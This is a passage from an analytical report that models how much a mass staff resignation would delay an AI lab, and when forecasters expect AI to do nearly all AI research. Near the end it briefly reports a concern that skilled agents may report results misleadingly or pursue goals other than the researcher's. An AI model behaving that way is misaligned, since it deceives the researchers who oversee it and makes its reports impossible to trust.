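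The trend also comes from tasks with a clear scope and automatic scoring. METR's tasks average 3.2 on its 16-point messiness scale. The work that would suffer most in a mass resignation, such as deciding which results to believe, is much messier. That work may be the last to be automated, in which case α would level off when the lab needed it to rise.

The simulation holds AI labour at ten times the original staff, although the same paper estimates that efficiency gains multiply the AI labour a fixed set of chips can supply by about 2.5 a year. With more agents, the shortage of people could slow the lab more relative to a fully staffed one, as in the static calculation.

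### When progress feeds on itself

The static formulas leave out how this month's discoveries help later research. Showing that extra thinking can achieve little in one month therefore doesn't rule out acceleration over several years.

Davidson and Houlden simulate this feedback in a lab where AI has replaced every researcher and the amount of compute is constant. They say that software has doubled when it has improved by as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would be worth. In this report's notation, with *w* as the weight on cognitive labour,

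time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β − λw)

Their central values are β = 0.25, λ = 0.6 and *w* = 0.5, so each doubling takes 2^−0.05, or 97 per cent, of the time the previous one took. Progress speeds up gently at first, then slows as software approaches its physical limit.

In their simulations, a lab that starts at half the speed takes twice as long to reach every later point, so a permanent slowdown would cause a delay that keeps growing. If the lab instead falls three months behind and then recovers fully, it would reach in month 15 what it would have reached in month 12, whether or not progress is accelerating. The delay stays at exactly three months as long as *r* compares the lab with a fully staffed one that has equally good agents, and nothing else depends on the date.

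Each month of delay leaves a lab further behind in capability when progress is faster. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. If a lab is three months behind a rival that makes three years of progress in a year, the gap equals nine months of progress at the old speed. If the rival makes ten years of progress in a year, the gap equals two and a half years. The gap would shrink again once the rival neared the limits of software, but by then the rival might have had much better models for a long time.

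Some inputs do depend on the date. In one variant of the simulation, AI's boost to research grows gradually over five years as computing power increases. A lab that had lost its staff would still receive new chips on schedule, so it could recover some of the lost time. But it might not be able to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic feedback loop in which higher output finances more research. The paper models the whole economy, but the same loop could run in reverse at a single lab if worse models brought in less revenue and investors became reluctant to fund more chips.

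A mass resignation could delay an acceleration in AI progress without preventing it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives two conditions for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. Agents must become more efficient, and the share of research that only humans can do must shrink, each fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Neither condition depends on the number of researchers, as long as some remain. Both hold in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

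### The assumptions that move the answer most

In the slow recovery at α = 0.6 with compute included, the lab loses 9.4 months of progress. The following table changes one assumption at a time from that case.

| Change | Months lost |
|---|---:|
| Fast rehiring | 1.6 |
| α keeps rising on trend | 3.2 |
| Half of the effect lost to duplication (λ = 0.5) | 5.3 |
| α of 0.8, or 0.4 | 5.7, or 10.8 |
| Weight on cognitive labour of 0.25, or 0.6 | 6.3, or 12.5 |
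| Agents worth 2.5 times the staff | 7.6 |
| Task elasticity of 0.3 | 11.4 |

The speed of rehiring matters most, because a lab that rehires slowly loses six times as many months of progress as one that rehires quickly. The value of α today matters much less, because people are still the bottleneck anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. But if α keeps rising, that factor of six falls to three, and whether automation continues matters nearly as much as whether people join. A lab whose staff resigned on principle might find hiring slow, so the length of its delay would depend mainly on whether its agents kept improving.

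### When a lab would barely notice

Suppose a resignation barely slows a lab if it delays its progress by less than one month, about as much as an ordinary schedule slip. With compute included and α fixed, staying under that limit takes an α of about 0.78 if the lab rehires fast and 0.95 if it rehires slowly. With a task elasticity of 0.3, the thresholds rise to 0.89 and 0.97. With agents worth 100 times the staff, they are about 0.90 and 0.98. For a lab that can't count on rapid hiring, the safest threshold is therefore an α of roughly 0.95 to 0.98, well above the 0.4 to 0.8 that seems likely for Anthropic now.

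If pace depended on cognitive labour alone, a lab with slow rehiring and agents that did ten times as much work as its staff could not meet the threshold at any α. Even if AI could do every task, the lab would lose 1.8 months because it had less labour. To lose less than a month, it would need agents that did at least 19 times as much work as its staff.

These thresholds leave out the halt and relearning, which could use up the whole month by themselves. At α = 0.95, a lab would lose about 20 days of progress to a three-week halt. If it rehired fast, it would lose another five days to the staff shortage, leaving less than a week for relearning. The halt and shortage alone would set it back more than a month if it rehired slowly. Once AI can do nearly all of the research, a lab preparing for a mass resignation would gain more from a tested handover plan than from automating the last few tasks.

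## Forecasts of when staff stop mattering to the pace

Almost nobody has forecast when a lab could lose its staff without slowing down. Forecasters have instead predicted when AI will reach other milestones, such as being able to replace a lab's programmers. To use these forecasts, one has to estimate α, the share of research tasks that AI can do without people, at each milestone. A lab that rehired slowly would need an α of about 0.95 to 0.98 to lose less than a month of progress.

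### What the milestones imply

The automated coder should arrive first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. If coding took 40 per cent of research time before AI, and agents could do all of it but nothing else, α would be 0.4. That is the bottom of the range that seems likely for Anthropic now, so an automated coder alone wouldn't make the staff dispensable.

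*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a milestone reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. α must be close to 1 at that point, because AI working alone has to do every necessary task at least passably.

A company that prefers AI to people can still lose a lot when the people leave. In the earlier example, the agents could do every task and did as much work as the staff, so the company would be indifferent between firing everybody and switching off the agents. A mass resignation still cut its cognitive labour by 45 per cent. The superhuman researcher has to beat a much better team than the lab's own. If that team could do six times as much work as the lab's staff, the agents would have to do at least as much as that team, and a mass resignation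 would cut cognitive labour by at most 13 per cent. With a weight of 0.41 on cognitive labour, research input would fall by at most about 5.5 per cent.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast an AI system that could build its own successor without people. This implies an α of 1, but the AI might still work more slowly than a lab with people in it.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the term "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab could manage without its researchers long before its models matched the best surgeons and barristers at the thinking parts of their jobs. Forecasts of such general AI are therefore best read as upper bounds on when staff stop mattering to the pace of research.

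### Turning longer tasks into a larger automated share

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more direct way to estimate a date. It converts growth in the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) into growth in α by counting the working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

How fast α grows therefore depends on how many long tasks there are. Above some length, the share of working hours in tasks longer than the horizon *h* follows a Pareto distribution, which means that it falls as a fixed power of *h*:

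1 − α = C × h^(−k)

Here *C* is a constant, and *k*, the tail index, is larger when long tasks are rarer. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimates *k* at 1.31, which gives the earlier figure of 60 per cent automated per doubling.

Raising α from 0.90 to 0.99 requires the human-only share to shrink tenfold, which takes log₂(10) ÷ 1.31, or about 2.5 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would take about 11 months. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 would take another 11 months, and α would never reach 1.

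*k* ranges from 0.52, which lengthens the first 11 months to 28, to 1.87, which shortens them to 8. Tadepalli fitted the tail to tasks longer than four hours, but only 15 of METR's 96 timed tasks took that long. Starting the tail at one hour gives 0.52. The high value comes from a study of open-source programmers, whom METR had asked to choose jobs of two hours or less. That request limited the number of long tasks in the sample, so 1.87 is probably too high for research.

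Few measured human times are also available for long tasks, where they would be most useful. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite take eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours. Raising α from 0.6 to 0.95 would require a time horizon about five times as long as today's. Even if today's horizon were only four hours, it would have to reach 20 hours, which is longer than any measured time in the suite.

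The next table applies the conversion to a lab with an α of 0.6 in mid-October 2026. The dates and the row for 0.98 are new calculations. The rest of the second column repeats the earlier estimates of the months lost if 90 per cent of staff resigned, rehiring was slow and α stayed where it was on the day they left.

| α | Months lost | Central case (k = 1.31, 131 days) | Slower doubling (k = 1.31, 196 days) | More long tasks (k = 0.52, 131 days) |
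|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 | January 2027 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | May 2027 | August 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | August 2027 | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | December 2027 | July 2028 | October 2029 |

The 196-day doubling time is METR's figure for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Starting from an α of 0.4 or 0.8 would move the central dates by only two or three months, so uncertainty about today's α matters less here than uncertainty about how much research consists of long tasks.

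### Does length make a task hard?

There is good reason to expect agents to fail more often at long tasks. Toby Ord has suggested that an agent may have a constant chance of going wrong in each hour of work. If that chance were 10 per cent, the agent would finish a one-hour task 90 per cent of the time but a seven-hour task only 48 per cent. If Ord is right, an agent that made fewer mistakes per hour would have a longer horizon, as the conversion requires.

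Test results fit this less well. Cunningham and colleagues cite the labs' own reports, in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but seldom solved complex debugging problems. If the models' true horizon were 40 hours, the fitted tail would put α at 0.96, compared with 0.70 for a horizon of 8 hours. Neither figure can be right for both kinds of work, and the higher one is hard to reconcile with how often researchers still have to step in when their agents fail.

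The two kinds of problem may differ in how easily an agent can check its progress. In an optimisation problem, it can run the program, see whether the score rose and try again, for 40 hours if necessary. In a debugging problem, it may see no sign of progress until it finds the fault. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where checking takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new model architecture.

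Judgement is an even clearer problem for the conversion, because a senior researcher may need only ten minutes to decide which idea deserves a large training run. The conversion implies that AI could have taken over such decisions years ago, but it may only now be catching up with people. In Anthropic's tests, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and the decisions that most need a senior researcher often can't be verified for months.

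Even a few tasks that longer horizons don't help with would change the dates considerably. If 5 per cent of research time went on decisions that a longer horizon doesn't help with, α in the central case would reach 0.9 after about nine months instead of seven and could never pass 0.95. If the share were 2 per cent, α would reach 0.95 after 12 months instead of ten but could never pass 0.98.

The forecasts also depend on how reliable the agents must be. METR's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons have grown at the same rate, but the 80 per cent horizon is shorter. If it were a fifth as long as the 50 per cent horizon, a lab that needed its agents to succeed 80 per cent of the time would reach any given α about ten months later than a lab that needed 50 per cent. After a mass resignation, a lab might need the higher success rate because few people would be left to notice failures.

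### What the forecasters expect

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might take over AI research at OpenBrain, a fictional lab. By the middle of 2027, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully, although the best researchers still add something through their judgement. Such a lab could lose nearly everybody and barely slow down, so long as those few researchers stayed. It might slow noticeably if they left, and a group that small could organise a walkout much more easily than a staff of a thousand.

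When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for general AI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, so the scenario was not a forecast that all this would probably happen in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

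In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of the automated coder in three ways, using METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI). They gave the most weight to uplift, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a trial, delays the date to May 2029, though METR thought the trial understated the true figure. Starting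 from 12, the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff claimed in the autumn, moves the date up to about February 2027.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But their inputs were largely the forecasters' own guesses, and AI Futures Project concedes that a subconscious wish to confirm existing views may have affected those guesses. An earlier model gives another reason for caution. Its date for a slightly stronger milestone was December 2028, while Lifland's own forecast was 2030, and by August he thought his own date looked better.

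The table lists the group's forecasts from 2026 in order, along with Clark's, which Cunningham and colleagues quote.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| April | Lifland | Automated coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| May | Clark | AI that could build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| August | Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
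| August | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November | Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which falls between the last two rows. That date is a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in seeming close to achieving it.

The jump between August and November came from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Every member of the group then moved their forecast for the superhuman researcher to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

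A change this large, based on one report, deserves some caution. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis most to judge whether the last few human tasks will hold research back.

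Zvi was already expecting fast progress and changed his forecast less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Forecasters outside this circle used to expect much less. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. These estimates now look too low, given that one lab may already have doubled its pace.

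Executives have also become more open about the trend. The Random Archivist reports in *2027*, a personal blog, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed, and that he expected more acceleration over the next year. Such remarks are evidence of the trend, but they can't show when Google could do without its researchers.

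### Reasons to expect later dates

Cunningham and colleagues treat progress as self-sustaining when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the number of points gained from better algorithms. They put the return at 1. From past models, they estimate that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points, which makes the third number 6.5. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

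Their estimate of the actual gain, 9 per cent per point, comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's own engineers reported, each point multiplied their productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09.

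The 12-fold figure from the autumn doesn't necessarily change this result. It would give 15 per cent a point only if Anthropic's best internal model scored no more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or two points above Opus 4.8, and it probably scores higher. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which averages since early 2025 could hide. Staff reported twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the internal model scored only five points above Mythos 5, each of those points was worth about 15 per cent.

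This calibration is stronger evidence against runaway progress than against staff becoming dispensable, because it holds chips and people fixed. Real labs keep buying chips, and more than half of the growth in time horizons appears to come from compute. Larger training runs could therefore push α past 0.95 even if AI's help with research never became self-sustaining.

A more relevant argument in the same paper concerns uneven progress. Suppose that two processes each account for half the computing cost of training a model. If AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls only by half. Some improvements are also limited in size. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts the gains it is good at finding and progress then depends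 on the rest. Forecasters who extrapolate from the middle of a spurt would set too early a date for the end of human involvement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to the data behind the forecasts. He compares it with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier than METR's tests and agents manage much shorter tasks. From June to October, the length of task that agents could complete 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

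If horizons on real research doubled only half as fast as on METR's tests, the central date for an α of 0.95 would move from August 2027 to June 2028, and the date for 0.98 to February 2029. But internal figures probably understate progress, because researchers choose which tasks to give their agents and are likely to try harder ones as the agents improve. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the doubling.

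Halstead gives another reason staff could matter for longer, which is that technically skilled agents can still report results misleadingly or pursue something other than what the researcher wanted. If these faults shrink more slowly than skill grows, they could become the bottleneck, and people would have to stay to catch them. The finding that agents could do the engineering for a research paper but not answer its question points to a similar gap.

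### Whether staff lose their leverage within a year

Scott Alexander warned on the blog Astral Codex Ten that lab researchers could start to become obsolete in 2027. The central case in the table of dates agrees, with α passing 0.95 in August 2027, nine months after he wrote. But that case assumes that a tail index fitted to 15 tasks is accurate, that the trend on tidy tests carries over to real research, and that no part of the research will keep needing human judgement. If any of these assumptions fails, the date moves to 2028 or later. This makes 2027 a reasonable early date, but 2028 or 2029 seems more likely.

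The advice to act soon doesn't depend on the exact year, because the loss shrinks long before it becomes negligible. In the central case, the lab would lose 9.4 months to a mass resignation in October 2026, 5.7 months to one in January 2027 and 2.4 months to one in May. Even with the lowest tail index, the loss falls to 5.7 months by June 2027. If α kept rising after the staff left, all these losses would be smaller.

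Executives in a close race might still concede a lot to avoid even a short delay, since a lab loses more progress with each month of delay when AI is advancing faster. But they might refuse to bargain at all if they believed the November forecasts, because they would expect to need most of their researchers for only a few more months.
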